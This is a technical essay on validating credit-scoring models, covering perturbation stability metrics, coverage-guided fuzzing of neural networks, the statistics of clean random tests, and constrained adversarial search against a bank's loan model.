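
Prakash and colleagues preferred the boosted trees to the linear model, which was the most stable, because the trees predicted default better and were not much less stable. The trees' AUC on the test data was 0.033 higher than the linear model's, so they would correctly rank about 33 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. The noise lowered the trees' AUC more than the linear model's, but the trees still had the highest AUC on the perturbed data.

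The test also addressed a concern that the boosted trees were overfitted. They had the largest gap between training and test AUC (0.035, against 0.008 for the linear model), which is a common sign of overfitting. If the model had memorised its training clients, small changes to the inputs should have made its predictions swing wildly. At low budgets, its predictions moved somewhat more than the other models' predictions, and the authors judged the difference acceptable.

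This conclusion is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how much stability to give up for better predictions, and ArPPV does not determine how much is acceptable. A bank that had to give every refused applicant a consistent reason might decide differently. The experiment also used only one dataset, and the ArPPV table has no error margins, so the small difference between the boosted trees and the neural network (0.159 and 0.149 with adaptive noise) might disappear if the models were retrained. For medical models, *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) proposes a more formal approach, in which the developer adds noise to the validation cases without changing their outcomes and includes performance on the noisy cases in the criterion for choosing a model.

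### Finding the unstable clients

A validator cannot tell what to fix from a single score for the model. Prakash and colleagues therefore went back to the rPPV of individual clients and looked for what the most volatile clients had in common. They did this for the boosted trees, with a budget of 2% on the numeric fields.

They first separated the 10% of clients with the highest rPPV from the rest and compared the two groups with the population stability index (PSI), which banks commonly use to detect changes in their client base. The tester divides a field into groups, finds the share of clients in each group, and calculates

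PSI = Σ (new share − base share) × ln(new share / base share)

A PSI of zero means that a field has the same distribution among volatile clients as among the others. In April, 88% of the volatile clients had repayment code 0 (revolving credit), compared with 51% of the others. That code alone adds (0.880 − 0.510) × ln(0.880/0.510), or about 0.20, to the field's PSI. Under raw noise, the September bill had a PSI of 1.51, so it appeared to be the most likely source of the volatility.

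Rare values can make the index infinite. This happened with April's repayment status because code 5 appeared among the other clients but not among the volatile ones, so the formula took the logarithm of zero. Only about two in 10,000 of the other clients had that code. Without it, the field's PSI is 0.85, well below that of the September bill. A tester can avoid the problem by merging rare codes before calculating the index.

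The second method fits a small decision tree that predicts a client's rPPV from the client's fields. Its first splits show which fields best separate volatile clients from stable ones. Unlike the PSI, the tree can also find combinations, such as a high bill with a low payment. Both methods pointed to the September bill under raw noise, but to the September repayment status under adaptive noise. A validator who tested with only one kind of noise would have investigated only one of these fields.

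Neither method proves that a field causes the instability, because bills, payments and repayment status are closely related and one can be a proxy for another. The last step is to perturb one field at a time and keep the others fixed. This confirmed the September bill as a source of volatility and also identified the payment made in August as one. The boosted trees were much less stable than the other two models when the September bill was perturbed.

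Sudjianto and Zhang list several reasons boosted trees can be this sensitive. Individual trees may fit the training data too closely, interactions between fields can amplify noise, and outliers can have too much influence. They recommend using shallower trees, stopping training earlier, penalizing complexity, and removing irrelevant fields. Developers can also train on deliberately perturbed records. Any of these remedies may make the model less accurate, so the validator has to repeat the accuracy tests as well.

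### Steep or unstable?

A high rPPV can reflect sensitivity, which is a justified strong response to an input. For example, a client who goes from paying on time to being two months late is much riskier, so a good model should respond sharply. But the rPPV is also high when a model is unstable, meaning that its response has no basis in how clients behave.

Prakash and colleagues use a partial dependence plot to separate sensitivity from overfitting. To draw it, the tester sets one field to the same value for every client, records the average prediction, and repeats this for other values. If the plot has one steep rise where an expert would expect one, the high rPPV there is probably sensitivity. For the September bill, the boosted trees produced a jagged line, while the neural network produced a smooth one with the same general shape, so at least some of the jags are probably overfitting.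 The August payment was a mixed case, with one sharp but uneven transition.

Like any average, though, the plot can miss a jump that affects only a few clients.

Real outcomes are a stronger check, because a justified jump in the prediction should match a jump in the default rate. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies a simple version of this check to tree ensembles that sort records into two classes. When a small change reversed the model's answer, the reversal was called anticipated if nearby training records had different outcomes, and unanticipated if they all had the same one. One public benchmark model had 258 reversals around 2,200 test records, of which 35 were anticipated, 137 were unanticipated, and 86 had too few training records nearby to judge. For a diabetes model, 389 of 392 reversals were anticipated, so a tester who counted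 every reversal as a fault would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

This check would be too lenient for credit. About 22% of the Taiwanese clients defaulted, so almost any group of similar clients includes both outcomes, and nearly every jump would count as anticipated. The tester would need to compare default rates on the two sides of the jump, which takes many clients. With 100 clients on each side and a default rate of 22%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the tester could confirm a jump from 20% to 45% but not one from 20% to 25%.

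### Does the paper's count measure monotonicity?

Prakash and colleagues also propose an automatic way to recognise instability. They argue that within a small neighbourhood a prediction should be monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as one field increases. This is sensible, because the risk should not rise, fall and rise again as a bill grows slightly. They count how often the second derivative of the prediction changes and call each change a monotone violation, of which a robust model should have no more than one.

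As described, the count does not measure monotonicity. Whether a curve rises or falls depends on its first derivative, the slope. The second derivative describes how the slope changes, or which way the curve bends. A curve can change the direction of its bend many times and still rise throughout, and it can turn from falling to rising while always bending the same way. The table shows both cases for predictions at equally spaced values of one field. The last column counts sign changes in the second difference (the change between successive differences), which a program would use to estimate the second derivative.

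| Shape | Predicted risk | Monotonic? | Sign changes in the second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising staircase | 10%, 10%, 12%, 12%, 14%, 14% | Yes | 3 |
| Dip | 14%, 11%, 10%, 11%, 14% | No | 0 |

The count is wrong in both cases. The staircase is the more serious one because every tree ensemble produces it. The prediction stays flat until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so a model that never lowers the predicted risk as a bill grows could still collect several "violations". This casts doubt on some of the evidence against the boosted trees, although their jagged plot for the September bill is a problem under any count. The paper suggests constraining predictions to move in one direction, which would remove any reversals but leave the steps, so a monotonic model could still do badly on the count.

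The wording may be a slip, and the program used in the paper may have counted changes in the sign of the slope, which would be the right measure. A validator who adopts the method should count those changes and ignore any too small to matter.

Chandra and colleagues define more precisely what the count seems designed to find. A glitch, in their definition, involves three inputs that differ in only one field, where the prediction for the middle value is either higher than both of the others or lower than both. Its size is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer values, so a large reversal over a short distance scores highest. If the prediction only rises, there is no glitch, even if the rise is steep or happens in steps. In a breast-cancer model, they increased one measurement from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, and the output went from 0.80 to 0.29 and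 back up to 0.71. Three cancer specialists agreed that this was an anomaly.

They also searched a bankruptcy model with 200 trees and found glitches in all 16 of its fields. However, the minimum glitch size in this search was only 0.001, with each field scaled to run from 0 to 1, so even a tiny reversal counted. The largest glitch, with a size of 0.26, is better evidence of a real problem. Their program finds glitches by solving an optimisation problem over the trees, so it can find one that random noise would miss, but it may also find one at a combination of field values that no client has ever had.

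### What a low score can hide

ArPPV is zero with no noise and rises as the noise budget grows. It should rise at large budgets, because a model that gave the same prediction for very different clients would be useless. Prakash and colleagues therefore recommend small budgets, but they have no rule for choosing one. Plotting ArPPV against several budgets is safer than relying on a single value, since two models' curves can cross. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) similarly plots a robustness curve for each network over a range of noise levels.

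A tester can check a tree ensemble without adding random noise to its inputs. The thresholds in the trees divide the possible clients into boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same prediction. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many boxes have a nearby box with a very different prediction when only chosen fields change. The count fell when they used regularisation, which penalises complex trees, as one would expect of a measure of instability. But the tester still has to define "nearby" and "very different", and an empty box counts as much as one with a thousand clients in it.

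ArPPV also has no absolute pass mark, and its developers advise using it mainly to compare models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) does set a limit for its credit model, which combines boosted trees with a neural network: small perturbations should change predictions by less than 0.05 on average. With perturbations of strength 0.01, which the paper describes as 1% of the input, the average change was 0.078 and the largest was 0.328. The model failed this test, although its AUC of 0.954 was the highest of the models tested. The 0.078 is an average absolute change, so it is not comparable with an ArPPV.

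A model that gave every Taiwanese client a 22% risk of default, regardless of the inputs, would have an ArPPV of zero, the lowest possible score, because no perturbation could change its predictions. Nobody would approve that model, because its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

A milder version of the same problem is harder to notice. Suppose a developer takes a good model and moves every prediction halfway towards 22%, so that 10% becomes 16% and 60% becomes 41%. This halves every change in prediction, and therefore the ArPPV. The AUC stays the same because the order of the clients doesn't change. The model looks twice as stable and just as accurate, but its probabilities are wrong. A bank that used them to set interest rates would overcharge its safest clients and undercharge its riskiest ones. Comparing predicted with actual default rates would reveal the error, so a validator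 should not accept a low ArPPV without that comparison.

A low score applies only to the kind of noise used in the test. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained credit models to resist one kind of perturbation and then tested them with others. The models became much more robust to the kind they had trained on and to closely related ones. Models trained against perturbations calculated from their own gradients gained much less protection against salt-and-pepper noise, a cruder kind of random corruption.

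## Can a fuzzer be guided towards a neural network's failures?

Random noise finds rare failures only by luck. Software testers improve the odds with coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps any input that makes the program do something new and mutates it further. Since 2017, researchers have tried to adapt this method to neural networks, with mixed results.

### How coverage guides a software fuzzer

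Suppose a program that reads loan files crashes only if a file begins with the letters LOAN. The program checks one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong one. Four random capital letters would match about once in 457,000 tries.

A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which lines of the program run. The first time an input starts with L, the program goes on to check the second letter, which runs code that no earlier input had reached. The fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it. If it changes one random letter at a time and always starts from the input it kept most recently, it reaches LOAN after about 400 tries on average, because it only has to find one letter at each stage.

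Code coverage can guide a fuzzer only if different inputs cause different code to run. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds tables of numbers. Odena and Goodfellow point out that the branches in its software depend mainly on the size of those tables, which the network's design fixes. A credit network would run almost the same code for a client with an 8% risk of default as for one with a 45% risk. After the first client, the fuzzer would record almost no new coverage and would have no basis for choosing one input over another.

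### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz (2018) was an early attempt to solve this problem. Instead of lines of code, it tracks activations, the numbers that a network's internal units (neurons) produce as they process an input. The loop is otherwise similar to that of a software fuzzer:

```
corpus   = seed inputs and their activations
failures = empty list
repeat until time runs out:
    x  = choose an input from the corpus, favouring recent ones
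    x' = mutate x, staying within the perturbation budget
    run the network on x' and record its output and activations
    if the output or activations fail the oracle:
        add x' to failures
    if the nearest stored activations are further away than L:
        add x' and its activations to the corpus
```

The fuzzer chooses input *k* from the corpus (its stored inputs) with probability

pₖ = e^(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t)

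where *t* is the current time and *tₖ* is the time when the input joined the corpus. If inputs arrive one unit of time apart, the fuzzer picks the newest about 63% of the time and the one before it about 23% of the time. Odena and Goodfellow expected recent finds to be more likely to lead to new behaviour, and this rule was faster in their tests than choosing evenly.

The fuzzer mutates an image by adding random noise, and it can limit how much the image differs from the original seed, even after many rounds of mutation. It mutates text by deleting, inserting or replacing one random character. An "objective function", which serves as the oracle, then checks whether the network has reached the state the tester is looking for, such as one containing an invalid number.

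To measure coverage, the fuzzer treats the activations as a point and finds the nearest point already in the corpus. Suppose it tracks two neurons, and the corpus contains the points (0.2, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.1). A new input that produces (0.3, 0.9) is 0.14 from the first point, so with a distance threshold of *L* = 0.5 the fuzzer discards it. An input that produces (1.5, 1.5) is about 1.4 from its nearest neighbour, so the fuzzer keeps it. If *L* is too small, nearly every input counts as new, and if it is too large, none does. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the last layer or the one before it.

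This rule leads the fuzzer towards unfamiliar behaviour, which may include a failure. A directed search, covered in the next section, instead uses scores or gradients to move towards a failure.

### What TensorFuzz found

Odena and Goodfellow ran three experiments and compared the fuzzer with random search in each.

The first was the search for the numerical error that the researchers had planted in a digit classifier. The fuzzer found it every time, while random search never found it in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. The error was in the loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A typical unsafe version takes the logarithm of a probability that the computer has rounded to zero. A gradient-based search would have been hard to set up because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being invalid.

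The experiment shows that the fuzzer can find a rare numerical error, but not that such errors are common. The error was in a calculation that developers need for training but that a live scoring system normally leaves out.

The second test compared a working digit classifier with a less precise copy, whose numbers were cut from 32 bits to 16. The fuzzer found disagreements between the two near most of the images it tried, while random search found no new ones with the same number of mutations.

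For the third, they trained a small language model on Shakespeare to continue a text one character at a time. The model was not supposed to repeat a word too often or produce any of ten banned words. After 24 hours, both methods had made it repeat a word too often. The fuzzer had also made it produce six of the banned words, compared with one for random search. They ran each method only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Modern language models need other methods, which a later section describes.

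It is unclear from the description whether the random search could mutate inputs it had already mutated, as the fuzzer did. If it could not, it stayed closer to the seeds, and some of the fuzzer's advantage may have come from searching farther from the seeds rather than from being guided by coverage.

### Neuron coverage and stricter measures

The best-known measure of coverage for neural networks is older than TensorFuzz. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), which described a tool that looks for inputs on which several similar networks disagree. For a set of tests *T* and a threshold *t*,

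neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same input covers 67% of them at a threshold of 0 but 17% at 0.75.

High neuron coverage can also be very easy to reach. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) warned in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a handful of inputs could reach 100%. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), Sun's group showed that 25 random images of digits covered nearly all the neurons in a classifier but missed several kinds of incorrect behaviour. If ordinary images cover nearly all the neurons, coverage soon stops giving a fuzzer any guidance.

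Pei and colleagues reported much lower coverage. All 10,000 test images covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in their three networks for classifying digits. Differences in networks and thresholds probably explain the gap. But in the same study, the test set for a malware detector covered 100% of the detector's neurons, so the problem is not confined to one digit classifier.

Researchers then proposed stricter measures:

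| Measure | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Reach each of *k* equal sections of a neuron's output range in training |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push a neuron's output above or below its range in training |
| Sign-sign coverage | Switch one neuron on or off, leave the rest of its layer as it was, and thereby switch a neuron in the next layer |
| Surprise coverage | Produce activations at many different distances from those of the training data |

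Sun and colleagues adapted sign-sign coverage from a rule that aircraft software tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself.

In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) built a fuzzer that could use any of six coverage measures. It also did more than TensorFuzz to keep mutated images meaningful. It could rotate, shift, stretch or slant an image only once, and could change either a few pixels by any amount or many pixels only slightly. They reported that the fuzzer raised coverage, found errors, and caught defects that appeared when they compressed a network.

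### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In early studies of coverage, the tests that achieved high coverage often came from methods designed to fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that these methods, rather than high coverage, probably explained the faults that the tests found.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage by increasing it. They used two standard attack algorithms, which follow a network's gradients to find small input changes that make its answer wrong. They added a term to each algorithm that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. They varied the settings to produce 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that read digits, recognised objects or steered a car.

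Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link between neuron coverage and the number of faults found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 negative results) and sometimes concentrated the network's predictions in fewer classes (21 negative results).

The added term competes with the attack's own goal, so some loss of faults was to be expected. The results are therefore mainly an argument against using neuron coverage (NC) as a target. Harel-Canada and colleagues also present them this way, writing that they "do not claim that NC is useless".

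Other researchers asked whether tests that raise coverage are more useful for repairing a network. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that quality did not rise with coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with more data and a refined design in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They retrained networks on failed tests that had increased coverage, and separately on failed tests that had not. The two groups showed no significant difference on 11 measures of quality, though there may still be a benefit too small for the experiment to detect.

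In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) got a similar result on a more practical task, finding people in crowded scenes. Mutated images exposed several thousand failures, and retraining on those failures made the detector considerably more robust. They found no further improvement from counting only failures that also increased coverage.

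### The defence of coverage

Some evidence supports using coverage-guided tools alongside gradient methods. Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient methods find more failures than DeepHunter. But retraining on one method's failures did not repair the failures found by the other, even when they limited DeepHunter to simple changes in pixel values. A tester who used only gradients would therefore miss some faults, although DeepHunter may find these because of its random mutations rather than its coverage measure.

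*CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applied coverage guidance to models that summarise or name pieces of program code. Its mutations preserved the meaning of the code, for example by renaming a variable or adding a line that never runs. Three models performed 85%, 22% and 28% worse on the resulting tests. Again, these figures measure the effect of the whole tool, not of coverage guidance alone.

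*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) offers another defence, suggesting that measures adapted from aircraft testing are more likely to be used in safety certification. That may be true, but a certifier could accept a measure that doesn't help testers find faults.

Newer measures may also work better than neuron coverage. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers and summarised 19 experimental studies. In one study, surprise coverage rose with the share of failing inputs in a test set, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. In another, a version of surprise coverage was the best way to rank inputs so that likely failures came first. But overall, they found only weak links between coverage and robustness or fairness, and called for measures tied more closely to the purpose of a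 test.

### The debate in 2026

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined NLC, a leading newer coverage measure. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together, without using a threshold. Kim and colleagues argue that it lacks three basic properties a coverage measure should have: adding tests never lowers the score, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and the score has a known maximum, so that the tester can tell when to stop.

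In their example, two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a single neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set has tested more. NLC's developers prevent such falls by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of +5 and −5 run first, and 100 if the other two do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest.

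They also argue that coverage and fault-finding are different goals. Tests made up entirely of unusual cases may find many faults yet leave most ordinary behaviour untested, while a broad set with high coverage may find no faults because the model is sound. This criticism is also a defence of coverage, because it implies that many studies judged coverage by the wrong standard.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures respond to novelty rather than error. The measures tracked variety better: coverage rose as expected with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 cases, and with the balance of categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the fuzzer increased the number of failures found by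 a few percent (the abstract gives 4.56% and the introduction 3.35%).

On this evidence, coverage is a fair measure of how varied a set of tests is, but a poor guide to where a network will fail. TensorFuzz's success with numerical errors may be an exception, though the evidence is one planted fault in one small network. Most critics counted adversarial examples, which are small deliberate changes that flip an answer, and gradients can be used to find those directly. Gradients offer no direct way to find invalid numbers, so searching for unfamiliar behaviour may be the best option.

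### What a bank can use

The most useful idea for a bank is to run the same inputs through two versions of a model and look for disagreements. Banks often validate a model in one system and run it in another, after engineers have rewritten it in a different language or stored its numbers less precisely. Xie and colleagues identify compression and the move to a new platform as points where defects can enter.

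The comparison works for any type of model, including tree ensembles. Suppose a tree sends clients left if their bill is less than 0.3 of their credit limit, and this threshold is stored in 32 bits as about 0.30000001. One client owes NT$12,000 on a limit of NT$40,000, a ratio of exactly 0.3. The development system also rounds the ratio to 32 bits, so it equals the threshold and the client goes right. The production system keeps the ratio in 64 bits, where it is slightly below the threshold, so the client goes left. The two systems may then give noticeably different probabilities of default.

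Random noise would almost never produce a ratio of exactly 0.3, but real clients with round numbers do. The tester can guide the fuzzer with little computation and no neurons by reading the thresholds from the trees and creating inputs at, just below and just above each one.

The tester also has to decide which disagreements matter. A difference in the eighth decimal place is ordinary rounding, so the test needs a tolerance. The test should count changed lending decisions separately, since even a tiny difference can move a client across the cut-off.

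A bank can also fuzz for numerical errors, especially in the calculations that prepare a model's inputs. Developers often take the logarithm of a skewed field such as the bill, but some Taiwanese clients have negative bills, which have no real logarithm. The ratio of payment to bill is also undefined when both are zero.

Checking only the final output can miss these errors. Many tree programs treat an invalid number as a missing value and return a normal-looking probability. Hall's tests showed how far a missing value can move a prediction. Odena and Goodfellow proposed adding checks for invalid numbers to the network's calculations. A bank can add the same checks at each step between the raw application and the score.

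### Coverage for models without neurons

Neuron coverage itself is of little use to most lenders, because most credit models are regressions or tree ensembles, which have no neurons. Guo and colleagues found that research on coverage is still concentrated on images, with less work on text, speech and malware.

For a tree ensemble, the closest equivalent is the share of leaves (the end points of the trees) that the tests reach. In a model with 200 trees of eight leaves each, every client reaches 200 of the 1,600 leaves. Unlike NLC, this measure never falls when the tester adds a client, does not depend on the order of the tests, and has a maximum of 100%. But the studies above tested neural networks, so they provide no evidence that covering more leaves finds more faults.

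Another approach measures coverage of the inputs instead of the model's internal workings. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed for neural networks in 2023. It uses a second network to compress each input into a few underlying features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with the number of faults found.

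A table of clients already has named fields, so a tester can count combinations without the second network. If the tester divides each of the 23 Taiwanese fields into at most five groups, there are 253 pairs of fields and up to 6,325 pairs of groups, such as "over 60" with "two months late in September". Each client covers 253 of the pairs of groups. There are up to 221,375 combinations of groups from three fields, which an automated test can still manage, but up to about 12 quadrillion from all 23.

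The count shows which kinds of client the tests have left out, and the fuzzer can then create them. Some pairs will stay empty because no such client can exist. The tester should list those pairs separately so that the fuzzer doesn't spend its time producing impossible clients.

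## How much does a random test that finds no failure prove?

A random test that finds no failure sets an upper limit on how often the model fails. The limit falls as the number of tests grows, but it never reaches zero, and it applies only to inputs like those in the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, and the tester draws *n* inputs independently. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

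(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations.

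If 10,000 random tests find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which still allows about 300 failures in a million similar cases. The true rate may be zero, but the tests cannot show that.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failures per million similar cases | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 input in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 99% |
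| 10,000 | 300 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.005% |

A run of 100,000 random tests can miss a fault that affects one input in 100,000. Such runs hit the fault once on average, but some hit it two or three times and 37% never do. A lender that scores a million applications a year would encounter this fault about ten times.

These figures count only failures that the oracle can detect.

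### Which cases are similar?

The rule of three applies only if the tests resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose a lender tests a model on the records of 10,000 past applicants, of whom 100 are self-employed, and finds no failure. For the self-employed alone, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100. If a new product raises their share of applications to a fifth, the test result is consistent with up to 6,000 failures per million applications instead of 300.

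A random test that finds no failure is harder to interpret when its inputs are invented. Hall's million random clients all lay on one straight line through the space of possible clients, so even a perfect result would have provided little evidence about real ones.

A change in the economy can also make old tests less relevant. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) points out that most robustness studies of financial models use data from a single stable period. Such studies cannot show whether a model becomes more fragile in a recession.

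### A hundred variants of one applicant

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the tester makes 100 variants of each of 100 applicants. This gives 10,000 tests, but the variants of one applicant share nearly all their details, so if one passes, the others probably will too.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per applicant and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same applicant.

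| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent number of independent tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

In a clean run every result is the same, so the tester cannot estimate *ρ* from the results. Counting applicants is safer and gives a limit of 3%. The extra variants are still useful because they search more thoroughly around each applicant. The 3% then refers to the share of applicants for whom 100 variants would have revealed a failure.

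A coverage-guided fuzzer also breaks the assumption of independence, since it builds new inputs from earlier ones. For ordinary software, *STADS* (2018) instead proposes measuring the remaining risk by the chance that the next input will make the program follow a new path. If the last new path appeared a million inputs ago, the estimate is one in a million, and the chance of finding a new bug should be no higher. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for guided fuzzers.

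### How directed search finds what noise misses

A random test ignores its earlier results. A directed search uses them to move towards a failure.

A hypothetical lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and its model gives one applicant 22%. The tester may make small changes to four fields in the application, each of which can take 20 values within the perturbation budget. Because of a fault in the model, one of the 20 values for each field lowers the predicted risk for no good reason. Together, these four trivial edits turn the refusal into an approval.

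A random test that redraws all four fields at once finds the right combination once in 160,000 tries. A simple directed search works as follows:

1. Score the seed input.
2. Pick one of the four fields at random and give it a random value within the budget.
3. Score the new copy. If its risk is the lowest so far, continue from that copy. If not, discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the risk falls below 15% or time runs out.

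| Edit that the search keeps | Predicted risk | Average tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed input) | 22% | – |
| Loan of NT$301,000 instead of NT$300,000 | 19% | 20 |
| Monthly income of NT$50,500 instead of NT$50,000 | 17% | 27 |
| Purpose "home improvement" instead of "home repairs" | 16% | 40 |
| Term of 37 months instead of 36 | 12% | 80 |

The search needs about 170 tries on average, because it can find the four values one at a time.

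With logistic regression or a neural network, the tester can search faster by calculating the gradient, which shows how the prediction responds to a small change in each field. The tester can then move every field in the harmful direction at once. If 16 fields can each move a model's score up or down by 0.1, random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.4, while a directed search moves it by 1.6. Random changes all point in the harmful direction only once in 65,536 tries on average.

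A tree ensemble has no useful gradient, because its output is flat between thresholds. The tester can use trial and error, as in the example, or train a neural network to imitate the trees and search the network instead.

Directed search is no better than chance if getting some of the values right doesn't change the score. For example, if only the full combination of four values changed the prediction, every other copy would score 22%.

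A directed search that finds no failure is also harder to interpret than a random test that finds none. The rule of three does not apply to the tries within one search, because each try depends on the one before. It does apply to the seed inputs if the tester chose them at random. It then gives an upper limit on the share of applicants for whom this particular search would find a failure, but a better search might find failures for more of them.

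### Rules that the search has to respect

A search will use any change that lowers the predicted risk, including changes that could never happen, unless the tester supplies the constraints that real data satisfy.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed by history | An applicant cannot change past repayments or a date of birth |
| Fixed by law or contract | The interest rate cannot exceed the legal maximum |
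| Limited choice | The lender offers terms of 36 or 60 months only |
| Order | The number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts |
| Arithmetic | The monthly instalment must match the loan's amount, interest rate and term |

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, write the last rule for Lending Club loans as

instalment = *A* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

where *A* is the amount, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the search raises the amount to $11,000, it must also raise the instalment to $365.36, or the record contradicts itself.

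A tester can let the search run freely and discard invalid records at the end, or repair each record after every step. The experiments below show that this choice can change the result greatly.

Somebody also has to write the rules down. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes a way to learn them from data and tests its search on loan processing, among other tasks. An expert needs to review the learned rules, because a pattern that held for every past applicant may be a coincidence.

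### A test of a real bank's system

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested a model that decides whether customers of BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, may overdraw their accounts. The model was a random forest, an ensemble of 500 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. It used 46 fields, 16 of which an attacker could alter, and classified 80% of the test requests correctly.

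The researchers first tried three existing attacks that didn't account for the bank's rules. These attacks changed the model's decision for 17% to 80% of the requests, but every altered request broke at least one rule, so none could have occurred in practice.

They then built CoEvA2, a directed search that imitates evolution. For each refused request, it creates 40 altered copies, keeps the better half, and combines and mutates those to make new ones. It repeats this for 10,000 generations. It scores each copy on four weighted aims: obeying the rules (1,000), asking for a large overdraft (100), getting approved (2), and staying close to the original request (1).

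The researchers ran the search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused. The table shows how often the search reached each goal, and what happened when they removed some of the aims.

| Aims in the score | Obeys the rules | Changes the decision | Does both | Does both, for an overdraft above 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| All except staying close | 0% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
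| All except a large overdraft | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Obeying the rules only | 0% | 57.2% | 0% | 0% |

The full search succeeded for about one request in twelve. Staying close to the original was essential, because copies that differed greatly from it always broke a rule.

The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but these came from only about 340 requests, or roughly 40 per request, which is the number of copies in each generation. The 8.45% is therefore the better measure of how widespread the weakness was.

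The search in the bottom row of the table, which the paper labels "random search", found nothing, but it is not a fair test of random noise. A noise test makes small changes to a real request. This search started with random values in the alterable fields, and nothing in it favored staying close to a real request. The study shows that a search needs the right objectives, but not how much better such a search is than small random changes.

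The researchers then retrained the model on 4,000 of the altered requests, correctly labeled, and ran the search on 4,000 new requests. It found nothing. By the rule of three, the same search would succeed on fewer than about one in 1,300 similar requests. A different search might succeed more often, since Niewzwaag's group found that training against one kind of perturbation can give much less protection against another.

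Searching is also slow. Each run of 4,000 requests took about 24 days on six processor cores, or about nine minutes per request, while a random test can score thousands of copies in seconds.

### Newer benchmarks

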